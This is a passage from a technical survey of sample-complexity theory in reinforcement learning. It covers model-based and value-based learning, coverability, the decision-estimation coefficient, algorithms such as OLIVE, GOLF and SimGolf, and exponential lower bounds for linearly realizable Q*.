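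The learner compares predictions with observations in step 4 using a set of test functions f(x, a, r, x′). The misfit of model M′ under the policy of model M is the largest gap, over these functions, between the mean that M′ predicts and the true mean. These misfits form a matrix, with a row for each model that supplies the policy and a column for each model under test. If the matrix has rank W, some W rows determine all the others, so W well-chosen policies are enough to detect every wrong model. The learner does not know which policies these are, but each failed round cuts the volume of an ellipsoid around the remaining candidates by at least two fifths. The number of rounds is therefore about HW, up to a logarithmic factor.

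The witness rank is a refinement of W: the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries lie between the models' average Bellman errors and their misfits. By this definition it is never larger than the Bellman rank, which uses only the Bellman errors. With W now standing for the witness rank, the algorithm needs on the order of

H³ W² A ln(|𝓜|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, if it selects the test functions in a suitable way.

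### Factored environments

In a factored environment, the state is a list of d variables, and each variable's next value depends only on the action and a few of the current variables. The witness rank of such an environment can be exponentially smaller than its Bellman rank. Sun and colleagues use these environments to prove that learning with a model class can take exponentially fewer samples than learning with the value class derived from it.

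In this construction, the learner takes d actions, each −1 or +1, and variable i of the state records the i-th action. The environment has a secret sequence of d actions. In the last transition, each variable that differs from the corresponding secret action changes to 2, and the rest stay the same. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

A learner that knows the 2ᵈ candidate models needs one episode to identify the right one. It plays any sequence of actions, checks which variables have changed to 2, reverses those actions, and earns the full reward in the second episode. For factored environments in general, the bound is of order d²L³HA² ln(1/δ)/ε², where L is the number of parameters in the transition probabilities.

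A learner that sees states only through the candidates' value functions does not get this information. At the last step all 2ᵈ functions are the same, because every candidate has the same reward function. They give the value 0 to every final state that contains a 2, whether one action was wrong or all were. The learner finds out only that its sequence was wrong, as in the binary tree. Sun and colleagues prove that any such algorithm that uses far fewer than 2ᴴ episodes (here H = d + 2) will, on some member of the family, return a policy whose value is at least ½ below the optimum with probability at least 1/3.

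The theorem depends on Sun and colleagues' definition of "model-free", under which an algorithm's only access to a state x is the list of numbers g(x, a), for all actions a and all g in a given class of value functions or policies. This definition covers Q-learning and policy gradient methods. It doesn't restrict the algorithm when the class contains every function of the state, since the list then identifies the state.

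The choice of class matters just as much. The lower bound uses the smallest class that is sure to contain Q*. Sun and colleagues show that the bound no longer holds if the class is modestly extended with value functions for 3d artificial reward functions, each of which checks whether one variable differs from −1, 1 or 2. This makes the class 3d + 1 times larger, which adds only 4.5 to its logarithm for d = 30, but the list of values now reveals the whole final state, so a handful of episodes is enough. The theorem therefore applies to learners that observe states only through the values of a small function class. Assuming completeness would not help them, because the original class is already complete at each step, for the same reason as in the binary tree.

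### The decision-estimation coefficient

The witness rank gives a sufficient condition. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, look for one that is also necessary. They measure a learner by its regret, which is the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy it plays, summed over T episodes. A policy drawn at random from those episodes has an average gap equal to the regret divided by T, so a bound on regret gives a bound on sample complexity.

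Their decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a reference model M̄, its current guess, and chooses a distribution ρ over policies. An adversary then chooses the true model M from 𝓜. For a number γ > 0, the coefficient is

dec_γ(𝓜, M̄) = min over ρ, max over M in 𝓜, of E[ J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) − γ D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ],

where π is drawn from ρ, π_M is the optimal policy of M, and M(π) is the distribution of everything the learner sees in an episode under π. The first two terms are the regret of the episode. The last measures how well the episode distinguishes M from the guess, and γ is the price the learner will pay for that information. If the coefficient is small, the learner can choose its policies so that whenever it does badly, it learns a lot.

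The binary tree and the factored environment show the difference when each has 30 secret actions and the guess is an even mixture of all 2³⁰ candidates. In the tree, an episode distinguishes a candidate well from the mixture only if it ends at that candidate's rewarding leaf. The learner can do no better than spread its policies evenly over the leaves, and the game's value stays above ½ until γ reaches about 180 million. In the factored environment, every candidate leads to a different final state whatever the learner plays. Each candidate's squared distance from the mixture is therefore almost 2 under every policy, and with γ = 1 it outweighs any possible regret.

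The algorithm, called Estimation-to-Decisions, plays this game once per episode. It computes an estimate M̂ from the data so far, solves the game with M̂ as the reference model, draws a policy from the resulting ρ, plays it, and updates the estimate. For a finite class, the estimate can be an average of the candidates weighted by their likelihoods. The analysis adds and subtracts γ times the squared distance between M̂ and the truth in every episode. Because M* is in 𝓜, it is one of the adversary's options, so regret minus γ times the squared distance is at most the coefficient. Summing over episodes gives

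regret ≤ T × (largest coefficient) + γ × (total squared estimation error).

The total estimation error is at most ln|𝓜| in expectation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives a high-probability version, ln|𝓜| + 2 ln(1/δ), from the same connection between log-likelihood and Hellinger distance, applied to data that depend on the learner's earlier choices. In the factored example, the coefficient is at most zero for every mixture of candidates when γ = 2, so the total regret is at most 2 ln(2³⁰), or about 42, over any number of episodes. A learner that reads off the secret sequence has a regret of at most 1.

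In the other direction, Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the two bounds are

- lower: the maximum over γ of min{ dec_γ × T, γ };
- upper: the minimum over γ of max{ dec_γ × T, γ ln|𝓜| }.

The lower bound holds because a learner must either lose reward by playing policies that distinguish the reference model from the worst alternative, or fail to notice when the alternative is true.

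The bounds do not quite match. Both restrict the adversary to models whose optimal value is not much higher than that of the reference, but they define "not much higher" differently. The upper bound also allows mixtures of models as references, and the original lower bound does not. Foster and colleagues report that follow-up work in 2023 closed both gaps. The upper bound still has a factor of ln|𝓜| that the lower bound lacks, and neither bound is always tight. For a bandit problem, a single decision among A actions, the coefficient is of order A/γ, and the lower bound gives the correct regret of order √(AT). If the rewards are linear in d features and the actions fill a unit ball, the lower bound gives √(dT), while the correct order is d√T.

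### Optimism, coverability and sharper bounds

Solving the game can be hard, and a simpler algorithm is often enough. In each episode, an optimistic learner keeps the models whose log-likelihood is within a threshold of the maximum, picks the one whose optimal policy has the highest predicted value, and plays that policy. This is the pessimistic method for fixed data, with a maximum over models instead of a minimum.

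This algorithm has a bound in terms of coverability. The model it picks has fitted the data from all earlier policies, so its total squared error on them is of order ln(|𝓜|/δ), up to logarithmic factors. Its regret, however, depends on its error along the new policy's path. A state-action pair can be unfamiliar only until the earlier policies' chances of reaching it add up to the highest chance that any single policy has. Summed over the pairs of one step, these highest chances are exactly the coverability C_cov. Xie, Foster and colleagues used this argument for value classes. For models, together with the simulation lemma, it shows that on the order of

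H C_cov ln(|𝓜|/δ) / ε²

episodes are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. In a block MDP with 10 hidden states per step, two actions and H = 10, coverability is at most 20. With a million models, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 340,000, however many different images the hidden states can produce. Low coverability is not necessary, though. In the factored example it is 2ᵈ, because each action sequence leads to its own state, and yet learning is easy.

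Wang and colleagues show that the same simple algorithm also has much sharper guarantees. In place of coverability they use the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which, at each pair, some model in the class can still be clearly wrong despite having been nearly right on all the earlier ones. With dimension d_E, the regret over K episodes is of order

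√( d_E × V × ln(|𝓜|/δ) ) + d_E ln(|𝓜|/δ)

up to logarithmic factors, where V is the sum over episodes of the variance of the total reward. No power of the horizon appears.

The simulation lemma as used above produces a factor of √H because it bounds the error at each step by its largest possible value. Wang and colleagues instead use the fact that two distributions with a small Hellinger distance between them have especially close means if one of them has a small variance. The variances of the individual steps add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most ¼ for any episode length.

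If the transitions are deterministic, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, even if the learner doesn't know they are deterministic. With fixed data and a single covered policy, deterministic transitions reduce the number of episodes needed from order C ln(|𝓜|/δ)/ε² to order C ln(|𝓜|/δ)/ε. For C = 5, a million models, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the number drops from about 840,000 to 8,400, ignoring constants.

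These results assume that the learner knows the reward function and that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If each step had its own unknown probabilities, ln|𝓜| would typically grow with H, and the bounds would grow with it. The algorithm is also not yet practical, because nobody knows an efficient way to search a large class for the most optimistic or pessimistic model that fits the data.

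### The price of modelling everything

All these bounds contain ln|𝓜|, and the models in 𝓜 have to describe everything the learner observes, even what doesn't affect the reward. Suppose a screen has 4,000 background pixels that flicker independently, each with one of ten possible probabilities. Covering every combination multiplies the number of models by 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. If there were a million models before, ln|𝓜| rises from 14 to about 9,200, and the bounds require about 550 times as much data.

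Plain maximum likelihood may not be affected this much in practice. If the background is independent of everything else and the class models it separately, the best-fitting model of the relevant pixels is the same with or without the background. Optimistic and pessimistic learners are affected because their threshold grows with ln|𝓜|, and a higher threshold admits models that fit the background perfectly but the relevant pixels badly.

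Foster and colleagues prove that adding observations unrelated to the model leaves the decision-estimation coefficient unchanged, so any added difficulty comes entirely from estimating the model. They also prove that some algorithm can replace ln|𝓜| with the logarithm of the number of policies that are optimal for some model, which may be far smaller. But the adversary in the game may then choose mixtures of models as the truth, which can make the coefficient larger.

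Realizability is also a much stronger assumption for a model class than for a value class. If every model in the class gets the flicker of one background pixel slightly wrong, the class does not contain the true model, even if it predicts every reward perfectly. A value class does not have this problem, because the flicker does not affect Q*.

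## When is a realizable value class enough for online learning?

A value class can be far smaller than the model class it comes from, but it gives the learner a weaker test. Since the learner never observes optimal values, it can only check whether a candidate f is consistent from one step to the next, that is, whether f = T f. Nobody knows whether a realizable value class and low coverability are enough for a learner with online access to do this from polynomially many episodes, and all known methods make some other assumption.

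Most of them explore by optimism, like the model-based algorithms of the previous section. In each round the learner picks the surviving candidate f with the highest predicted value at the start and plays its greedy policy π_f. As long as Q* survives, this prediction is at least the optimal value. The gap between the prediction and what π_f actually earns is

(predicted value of f) − J(π_f) = sum over h of E[ f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − max over a′ of f(xₕ₊₁, a′) ],

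where the expectation runs over episodes under π_f. (On the right, each predicted value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus.) So either π_f is close to optimal, or f violates f = T f somewhere along π_f's own path and the learner can rule it out. Ruling out one candidate per round would be far too slow, so everything depends on how many others the same data can eliminate.

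### Low Bellman rank

OLIVE, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, tests candidates by their average Bellman error. For a candidate f, a step h and a policy π, this is

𝓔ₕ(f, π) = E[ f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − max over a′ of f(xₕ₊₁, a′) ],

where π chooses the actions before step h and f's greedy policy chooses aₕ. For Q* it is zero under every π. Since nothing is squared, a sample average estimates it without double-sampling bias, and OLIVE does not need completeness.

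The two-step example from the first section illustrates a round of OLIVE. Suppose p = ½ and action a in state w gives a reward of 0.3, but some candidates predict 0.9. One of these candidates has the highest prediction at the start, 0.9, so OLIVE plays its policy, b and then a, and gets 0.3. The candidate's values for the two steps are consistent with each other, so the whole error of 0.6 is at the second step.

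OLIVE now plays b again, but follows it with a random action in w. For each surviving candidate g, it averages g's value minus the observed reward over the episodes in which the random action was g's greedy action. OLIVE can use the same episodes for all candidates, though it needs A times as many. It then eliminates every candidate whose average is clearly different from zero, including candidates whose policies it has never played.

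The Bellman rank measures how widely the result of such a round applies. For each step h, the errors 𝓔ₕ(f, π_g) form a matrix with a row for each policy π_g and a column for each candidate f. The Bellman rank B is the largest rank of these H matrices. In the example, every policy is as likely to reach u as v, so a candidate's errors at the second step depend only on its average error over u and v and its error in w. The rank is therefore at most 2. A candidate that is 0.1 too high in u and 0.1 too low in v passes the test, but this does no harm because no policy can reach u more often than v.

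Suppose the learner knows the averages exactly. If f has survived all earlier rounds at step h, its error is zero under every policy used in those rounds. If its error under its own policy is not zero, the row of π_f cannot be a linear combination of the earlier rows. Each round at step h therefore adds a linearly independent row. This can happen at most B times per step, so OLIVE stops after at most HB rounds. With finite data, the learner can only check that the errors are small, and a volume argument like the one for the witness rank gives the same count up to a logarithmic factor.

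The errors of surviving candidates must be small enough for this argument to work, so OLIVE eliminates at a threshold of about ε/(12H√B). Estimating all candidates that accurately takes on the order of H²BA ln(|𝓠|/δ)/ε² episodes per round. Over HB rounds this comes to

H³ B² A ln(|𝓠|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the block MDP of the previous section, with 10 hidden states per step, two actions and H = 10, the Bellman rank is at most 10. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression is about 340 million. Jiang and colleagues also give a lower bound of order HBA/ε² for environments with few states, so the powers of H and B may be improvable.

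The rank is often low in the standard models. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for any value class, it is at most the number of states, the rank of the transition matrix, or the number of hidden states behind the observations, depending on the model. The hidden-state bound holds even if the observations don't reveal which state the learner is in, as long as the candidates depend only on the current observation.

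### Errors that cancel

The bound for hidden states assumes that each hidden state produces its observations in the same way regardless of the learner's earlier actions. A background that persists breaks this assumption, because those actions may have depended on the background.

Suppose a screen shows 20 random black or white pixels that stay the same for the whole episode and have no effect. Action a leads to a state L that gives reward 0.5, and action b leads to a state R that gives reward 0.7. For each non-empty set S of pixels, the value class contains a function f_S that correctly assigns R 0.7 but assigns L 1 if the number of black pixels in S is odd and 0 if it is even. At the start, f_S assigns each action the same value it assigns the state that action leads to. Together with Q*, the class has 2²⁰ functions, about a million.

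The greedy policy of f_S plays a when the number is odd and b when it is even. f_S predicts a value of 0.85 for this policy, but its actual value is 0.6. The next table shows the errors of f_S at the second step under its own policy and under the policy of another false candidate, f_S′.

| Second-step error of f_S | Under its own policy | Under the policy of f_S′ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0 |
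| Average of the square | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The policy of f_S visits L only when f_S overestimates L. Under any other candidate's policy, half the visits to L come with an odd number of black pixels in S and half with an even number, so f_S's errors of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero. Each round of OLIVE therefore eliminates exactly one candidate. Q* predicts only 0.7, so OLIVE reaches it after 1,048,575 rounds.

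The Bellman rank of this problem is also 1,048,575, but its coverability, measured over states, is only 2. Each background has probability 2⁻²⁰, so no policy can reach L or R with a given background more often than that. Xie and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that OLIVE can need a number of episodes proportional to the number of backgrounds, even when coverability is bounded by a constant.

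### Coverability and completeness

Squared errors cannot cancel. The last row of the table shows that f_S has a squared error of 0.125 under every false candidate's policy, so data from one of them count against all. GOLF, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this. In each episode it

1. picks the surviving candidate with the highest predicted value at the start;
2. plays its greedy policy once and stores the transitions of every step;
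3. computes, for each f in 𝓠 and each step, the squared temporal-difference error of f on all stored transitions, minus the smallest error that any g in 𝓠 achieves on the targets built from f;
4. keeps the candidates for which this difference is at most β at every step.

The threshold β is a constant times ln(TH|𝓠|/δ), where T is the number of episodes. At the end, GOLF returns the policy it used in a randomly chosen episode.

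In the pixel example, every false candidate's difference at the second step grows by 0.125 per episode on average. With δ = 0.05, T = 1,000 and a constant of 1, β is about 24, so GOLF eliminates all million false candidates after about 200 episodes.

Step 3 uses the correction for double sampling from the second section. Realizability ensures that Q* is in 𝓠, and step 3 keeps it because its targets average to Q* itself, so no other function can fit them much better. Step 3 must also remove false candidates, but if 𝓠 does not contain T f, the best g may fit the targets of f no better than f does. The difference between their losses is then close to zero, and step 3 keeps f however wrong it is. Completeness prevents this by guaranteeing that every function kept has a total squared Bellman error of order β under the policies played so far.

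Xie and colleagues use the coverability argument that the previous section applied to models to bound the regret that a surviving value function can still cause. State-action pairs that past policies have not yet explored enough add at most 2C_cov to the regret for each step of the horizon, or at most 400 in total for H = 10 and C_cov = 20.

For explored pairs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error on the new policy's path by the product of two square roots. One contains the survivors' squared errors on past data, summed over episodes, which is of order βT. The other contains the sum over episodes and pairs of

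(probability under the new policy)² / (total probability under past policies).

For a single pair this sum grows only logarithmically in T, because every visit also increases the denominator. Over all pairs it is of order C_cov ln T. The regret is then of order H√(C_cov β T ln T), and GOLF needs on the order of

H² C_cov ln(|𝓠|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the block MDP this is about 3.4 million, a hundredth of OLIVE's figure, with constants ignored in both.

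Weaker forms of coverage help with fixed data but are not enough for online learning. If the distribution μ in the definition of coverability had to cover only the optimal policy, μ could be that policy's own occupancy. The coefficient would then be 1 in every environment, and the binary tree would count as easy. Xie and colleagues also consider a condition that compares only the candidates' Bellman errors under μ and under other policies. They prove that online learners can still need exponentially many episodes under this condition, even with two actions and a complete class.

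They also define the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which bounds GOLF's regret directly. This coefficient is small whenever coverability or one common version of the Bellman rank is small, so GOLF with a complete class has low regret in both kinds of environment.

### Density ratios in place of completeness

Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning*, return to average errors and prevent the cancellation by weighting the data. Besides 𝓠, their learner has a class 𝓦 of weight functions, which contains the ratio

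w(x, a) = d^π(x, a) / d^π′(x, a)

for every pair of policies in Π. If π′ collected the data, multiplying each Bellman error by w gives the average error that f would have under π. The learner can then check f on the paths of policies it has not played. Since the error enters without a square, the test needs no completeness, and Q* passes it for every weight function.

In the pixel example, suppose the data come from many different false candidates. Then about half of all backgrounds appear with L, whatever the set S. For the policy of f_S, the weight in L is about 2 when the number of black pixels in S is odd and 0 when it is even. The weights remove the visits on which f_S is too low, so the average error of f_S rises from 0 to 0.25.

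The algorithm, GLOW, keeps a candidate only if it passes this test for every w in 𝓦, and otherwise explores optimistically like GOLF. The difficulty is that a new policy may go where no earlier policy went, which makes the ratio infinite. GLOW therefore cuts off all weights in episode t at γt, for some small γ. A lower cutoff makes the averages less noisy but hides errors in unexplored regions. The hidden errors add up to order C_cov/γ per step over all episodes, by an argument much like the one for GOLF, and the noise adds up to order γT ln(|𝓠||𝓦|/δ). Balancing the two gives a bound of

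H² C_cov ln(|𝓠||𝓦|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, which is GOLF's bound with |𝓠||𝓦| in place of |𝓠|.

This version requires 𝓦 to contain ratios to mixtures of policies, because the data come from all earlier episodes. If 𝓦 contains only ratios between pairs of policies, the learner can build the mixture ratios from those, but the number of possible mixtures grows exponentially with the number of policies mixed. The logarithm of the class size therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, and GLOW has to play each policy many times to compensate. The bound becomes H⁴C_cov² ln(|𝓠||𝓦|/δ)/ε⁴, and Amortila and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on ε can be improved to ε⁻².

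Assuming realizable ratios is weaker than assuming a realizable model class, because a model determines the occupancy of every policy. In a block MDP, the learner can leave out the most complicated part of the model, the probability that a hidden state produces a given image, because this factor is the same for all policies and cancels in the ratio. But when policies can react to a persistent background, the ratios also depend on the background, as in the example.

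### Returning to earlier states

With local simulator access, the learner needs neither completeness nor a second class. SimGolf, the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues, changes the third step of GOLF. After each episode, it returns to every state-action pair on the path and draws K new rewards and next states from each. For each candidate g, the average of r + max over a′ of g(x′, a′) over these K draws estimates the backup (T g)(x, a). SimGolf uses the same draws for all candidates. It then keeps the candidates whose squared differences from their estimated backups, summed over all episodes, are below a threshold at every step.

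In the double-sampling example of the second section, the wrong function (0.5; 0.25, 0.75) had a lower loss than the true function (0.5; 0, 1) because its targets varied less. Averaging K = 100 draws divides the variance of the targets by 100. The true function then has an expected loss of 0.0025. The wrong function has a higher expected loss of 0.0631, with 0.0006 from the first step and 0.0625 from its error at the second, which averaging doesn't reduce.

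GOLF needs completeness only to estimate backups, and it needs these estimates only at pairs it has already visited, which are the pairs a local simulator lets the learner return to. Mhammedi and colleagues prove that Q*-realizability and low coverability are then sufficient, with a bound of order

H⁵ C_cov² ln(|𝓠|/δ) / ε⁴

samples, up to logarithmic factors. They let the reward of each single step range from 0 to 1, which includes the case of a total reward between 0 and 1, so the bound applies here unchanged.

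The fourth power of 1/ε comes from the resampling. SimGolf plays N episodes, with N of order 1/ε² as for GOLF. Because the leftover variance adds up over all N episodes, K must grow in proportion to N, so the total number of draws, HNK, grows like 1/ε⁴. For the block MDP, the expression is about 6.7 trillion, two million times the figure for GOLF, which requires completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues do not claim that the powers are the best possible.

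### Irrelevant noise that persists over time

SimGolf solves the problem of learning in an exogenous block MDP, which earlier methods had not solved. The hidden state in such an MDP has two parts. The relevant part, which has S possible values at each step, responds to the learner's actions and determines the rewards. The other part, which may have infinitely many values, evolves on its own, like a film playing on a television in view of a robot's camera. The correct decoder is a function that recovers the relevant part from each observation. The learner has a class Φ of decoders that contains the correct one.

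Coverability is at most SA, however complicated the noise. Reacting to the noise never helps a policy reach a particular observation. For each relevant state, a single policy that ignores the noise maximizes the probability of every observation with that state. The maximum probabilities therefore sum to at most 1 for each of the S relevant states, and the actions contribute the factor A. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, coverability is essentially the only useful structural property proved for these environments.

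Q*-realizability is also easy to arrange. Q* depends on the observation only through the relevant state, so the learner can use the class of all functions that apply a decoder in Φ to the observation and then look up a value for the decoded state and the action. With the values rounded to a fine grid, the logarithm of this class's size grows with SA + ln|Φ|.

The class may not be complete when a film plays in the background. In an ordinary block MDP, the next observation depends only on the current hidden state and the action. The backup of any function therefore depends only on these two, and the class contains it because Φ contains the right decoder. With the film, the value of a candidate with a wrong decoder may depend on the frame being shown. Its value at the next step then depends on the next frame, which depends on the current one, so its backup depends on both the room and the film.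 The class may contain no such function. Xie and colleagues know of no general way to build a complete class from the decoders, so their guarantee for GOLF holds only if the class happens to be complete.

Earlier online algorithms avoided the problem by assuming that the relevant part moves deterministically, or by restricting how the two parts combine into an observation. With a local simulator, SimGolf needs neither restriction. Its bound is of order H⁵S³A³ ln|Φ|/ε⁴ and does not depend on the number of noise states.

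### What a practical algorithm needs

OLIVE, GOLF, GLOW and SimGolf search the class for the most optimistic function that fits the data, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for large classes in general. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), which replaces the search with regression and other convex optimization problems.

RVFS estimates the value V(x) of each state under a good policy, and keeps a short list of informative state-action pairs for each step. To estimate the values at a step, it starts from the listed pairs, runs to the end of the episode, and fits the total rewards it observes. It uses these totals as targets instead of estimates of later values, so the targets don't involve a Bellman backup of the fitted function. To choose an action, it uses the simulator to sample next states for each action and compares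 their estimated values.

RVFS tests its estimates for later steps before using them. It runs the simulator forward from the listed pairs and checks, at the states it reaches, whether all functions that fit the data agree about what comes next. If they disagree, the data do not cover this part of the environment, so RVFS adds the new pair to the list and refits the values. Once all tests pass, it trains a policy to imitate its own choices, so the final policy can run without the simulator.

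The guarantee requires stronger assumptions than SimGolf's. In place of low coverability, RVFS needs low pushforward coverability, the best pushforward concentrability that any data distribution could achieve. It also needs one of two sets of realizability conditions:

- The classes contain the optimal state values and an optimal policy, and in every state the best action beats all others by at least a fixed gap.
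- The value class contains the values of every policy, and the policy class contains the greedy improvement of every policy.

The algorithm uses on the order of C_push⁸H²³A/ε¹³ samples, where C_push is the pushforward coverability. For the block MDP, C_push is at most 10 and the expression is about 2 × 10⁴⁴. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, given a solver for the optimization problems, but the sample bound is far too large to guide an application. The algorithm's design is closer to practice. Mhammedi and colleagues compare it to AlphaZero, which also combines search with learned values, and to Go-Explore, which also returns to a list of interesting states.

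Persistent noise can make pushforward coverability very large. In the 20-pixel example, each start state leads with certainty to a version of L or R with the same background. There are 2²¹ such states, so the coefficient is about 2 million, while coverability is only 2. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore assume that the noise is only weakly correlated over time. Under this assumption, the probability of seeing two given noise states in a row is at most C_exo times what it would be if they were independent. C_exo is 1 for pixels redrawn at every step and 2²⁰ for the fixed pixels. When C_exo is small, a variant of RVFS that randomly rounds its value estimates can learn exogenous block MDPs from a realizable decoder class alone.

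### The open question

It is unknown whether a learner without a simulator can drop the extra assumptions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* states the problem as follows. Let 𝓠 be a value class that contains Q*. With online access, can a learner find an ε-optimal policy, with probability at least 0.99, from a number of episodes polynomial in C_cov, log|𝓠|, A, H and 1/ε?

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the answer is no. They argue by analogy with learning from fixed data, where Q*-realizability and a low concentrability coefficient are not enough. The analogy is suggestive but not conclusive, because an online learner can choose its own data, and a problem that is hard with fixed data may not be hard online.

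Nobody appears to have published an answer, and work from 2026 still assumes completeness as well as coverability, including *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), which studies learning under privacy constraints. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) develops a form of the decision-estimation coefficient that gives regret bounds depending on the size of the value class instead of the model class. It matches GOLF's √T regret, but it also assumes completeness for environments with low coverability.

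*An Incomplete Theory for RL* derives two constraints on any proof that the answer is no. One concerns the sizes of the classes. Such a proof would construct a family 𝓜 of environments and show that no algorithm can learn all of them. But a learner that knows the family can use it as a model class, and then needs only polynomially many episodes in C_cov and ln|𝓜|. So ln|𝓜| must be exponential in H. The logarithm of the number of value functions must stay polynomial, or the result would say nothing about the question. There must also be exponentially many optimal policies, because otherwise the learner could try them one by one. Roughly, the sizes have to be

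|𝓜| ≈ 2^(2ᴴ), and |𝓠| ≈ |Π| ≈ 2ᴴ.

For H = 30, ln|𝓠| is about 21 and ln|𝓜| is about 744 million. An enormous number of environments must share each optimal value function, and the learner must be unable to tell which value function is correct.

The usual hard cases do not have this form. In combination locks with rich observations, each hidden state emits its own large set of images. These locks have few optimal policies but about as many value functions as models. Li uses them to prove that low coverability is not enough for a learner with only a policy class, even if it has a generative model. They cannot settle the question for value classes, because ln|𝓠| is exponential in H.

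The other constraint comes from SimGolf, which shows that the problem is tractable with a local simulator. The hard environments must therefore become easy once the learner can return to states it has visited. Few known lower bounds separate online access from local simulator access in this way. One concerns policy classes and has the same wrong sizes as the combination locks. Another applies when Q* is linear in known features, and its construction seems specific to that case.

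## Is it enough that values are linear in known features?

Much of what theorists know about value classes that are realizable but not complete concerns linear ones. Here the learner knows a feature map φ, which assigns a d-dimensional vector to every state and action, and some unknown parameter vector θ satisfies

Q*(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ⟩

for all of them, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. (Some authors allow a different θ at each step.) A finite grid that approximates every such function has a size whose logarithm is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The linear Q* problem asks whether a number of samples polynomial in d and H is then enough, without any assumption about coverage.

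There were good reasons to expect linearity to be enough. When H = 1, the problem is a linear bandit, for which on the order of d²/ε² samples are enough regardless of the number of actions. For longer episodes, knowing Q* at d state-action pairs with linearly independent features would determine θ, and therefore Q* everywhere. Linearity also rules out the binary tree from the second section unless the features have at least 2ᴴ dimensions. In each of the tree's 2ᴴ candidate environments, a different leaf has value 1 and the others have value 0, so the optimal value functions are linearly independent and no smaller feature map can represent them all.

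### An exponential lower bound

A construction close to the tree needs far fewer dimensions if the features of different leaves are only nearly orthogonal. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 2,653-dimensional space contains a billion unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −¼ and ¼. Du and colleagues used such vectors in 2019 to prove a lower bound for features that represent Q* approximately, a case that a later section covers. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) made the representation exact in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*.

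The construction has k environments with the same number of actions, and assigns each action a a vector v_a that is nearly orthogonal to the others. Each environment has a secret action a*, which is the best action in every state. Taking a* gives a reward and ends the episode. Before the last step, any other action gives no reward, and it leads deeper into a tree unless it repeats an earlier action, which ends the episode. At the last step, actions other than a* give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability.

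If the inner products are at most ¼ in size, the optimal values at step h are

Q*(x, a) = τ ( cₕ + 1.5^(H−h+1) σ(x, a) ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ ), with τ = 1/(3 × 1.5ᴴ).

Here cₕ is a known constant and σ(x, a) is a known number between ¼ and 1, so Q* is linear with parameter vector τ(1, v_a*). At the start of a long episode, the secret action has value about 0.75 and every other action has value at most 0.5. The values then shrink by about a third per step and are of order τ at the end.

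This formula has to satisfy the Bellman equation in every state. A wrong action a leads from x to a state x′ where the learner can still play a*, so the value of a in x must equal the value of a* in x′. Weisz and colleagues set σ to 1 at the start, and afterwards to

σ(x′, a′) = 0.625 + 1.5 σ(x, a) ⟨v_a, v_a′⟩.

In a two-step version with c₁ = 1.4375 and c₂ = 0.5, an action a with ⟨v_a, v_a*⟩ = 0.2 is worth τ(1.4375 + 2.25 × 0.2) = 1.8875τ at the start. In the next state, σ for the secret action is 0.625 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.925, so that action is worth τ(0.5 + 1.5 × 0.925), which is also 1.8875τ. The rule works for whichever action a′ is the secret one. All k environments can therefore use the same features, which contain no information about a*.

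A generative model doesn't help much either. Until the learner plays a*, the transitions are the same in every environment, and only the rewards at the last step depend on a*. The learner can query the last step directly, but with H = 30 a wrong action yields a reward there with probability at most 1.7 in a million. The learner must either guess a* among the k actions or make on the order of 1/τ queries before it sees any reward. With 60 steps and about 3,300 features, an algorithm that guarantees a loss of at most 0.07 needs almost nine billion queries on average in at least one of the environments. The general lower bound is of order min{exp(cd), 2ᴴ} for some constant c > 0. This bound doesn't contradict the guarantee for SimGolf in the previous section, because the coverability of this tree is exponentially large.

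### Fewer actions

The number of actions in this construction is exponential in d, which leaves open a bound polynomial in d, H and A. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) rules out that bound too. In its environments, the learner searches for a secret corner of a p-dimensional cube, taking several steps to move from one guess to the next. Successive guesses have to differ substantially, and each wrong one multiplies the reward still available by a factor below 1.

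The factors make the optimal value in every state a polynomial of degree four in the coordinates of the secret corner. There are about p⁴ products of up to four coordinates, so taking these products as the unknown parameters makes Q* linear in d ≈ p⁴ features. The lower bound is exponential in min{d^¼, √H}, and it holds even when the number of actions is only about as large as this exponent. The exponent grows slowly, and ignoring constants, it reaches 30 only with 810,000 features and 900 steps.

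When the number of actions A is fixed and transitions are deterministic, a local simulator makes the problem tractable. The bound is polynomial in (dH/ε)ᴬ, so it grows exponentially with A. The 2021 paper leaves open whether the result extends to random transitions.

### A margin for the best action

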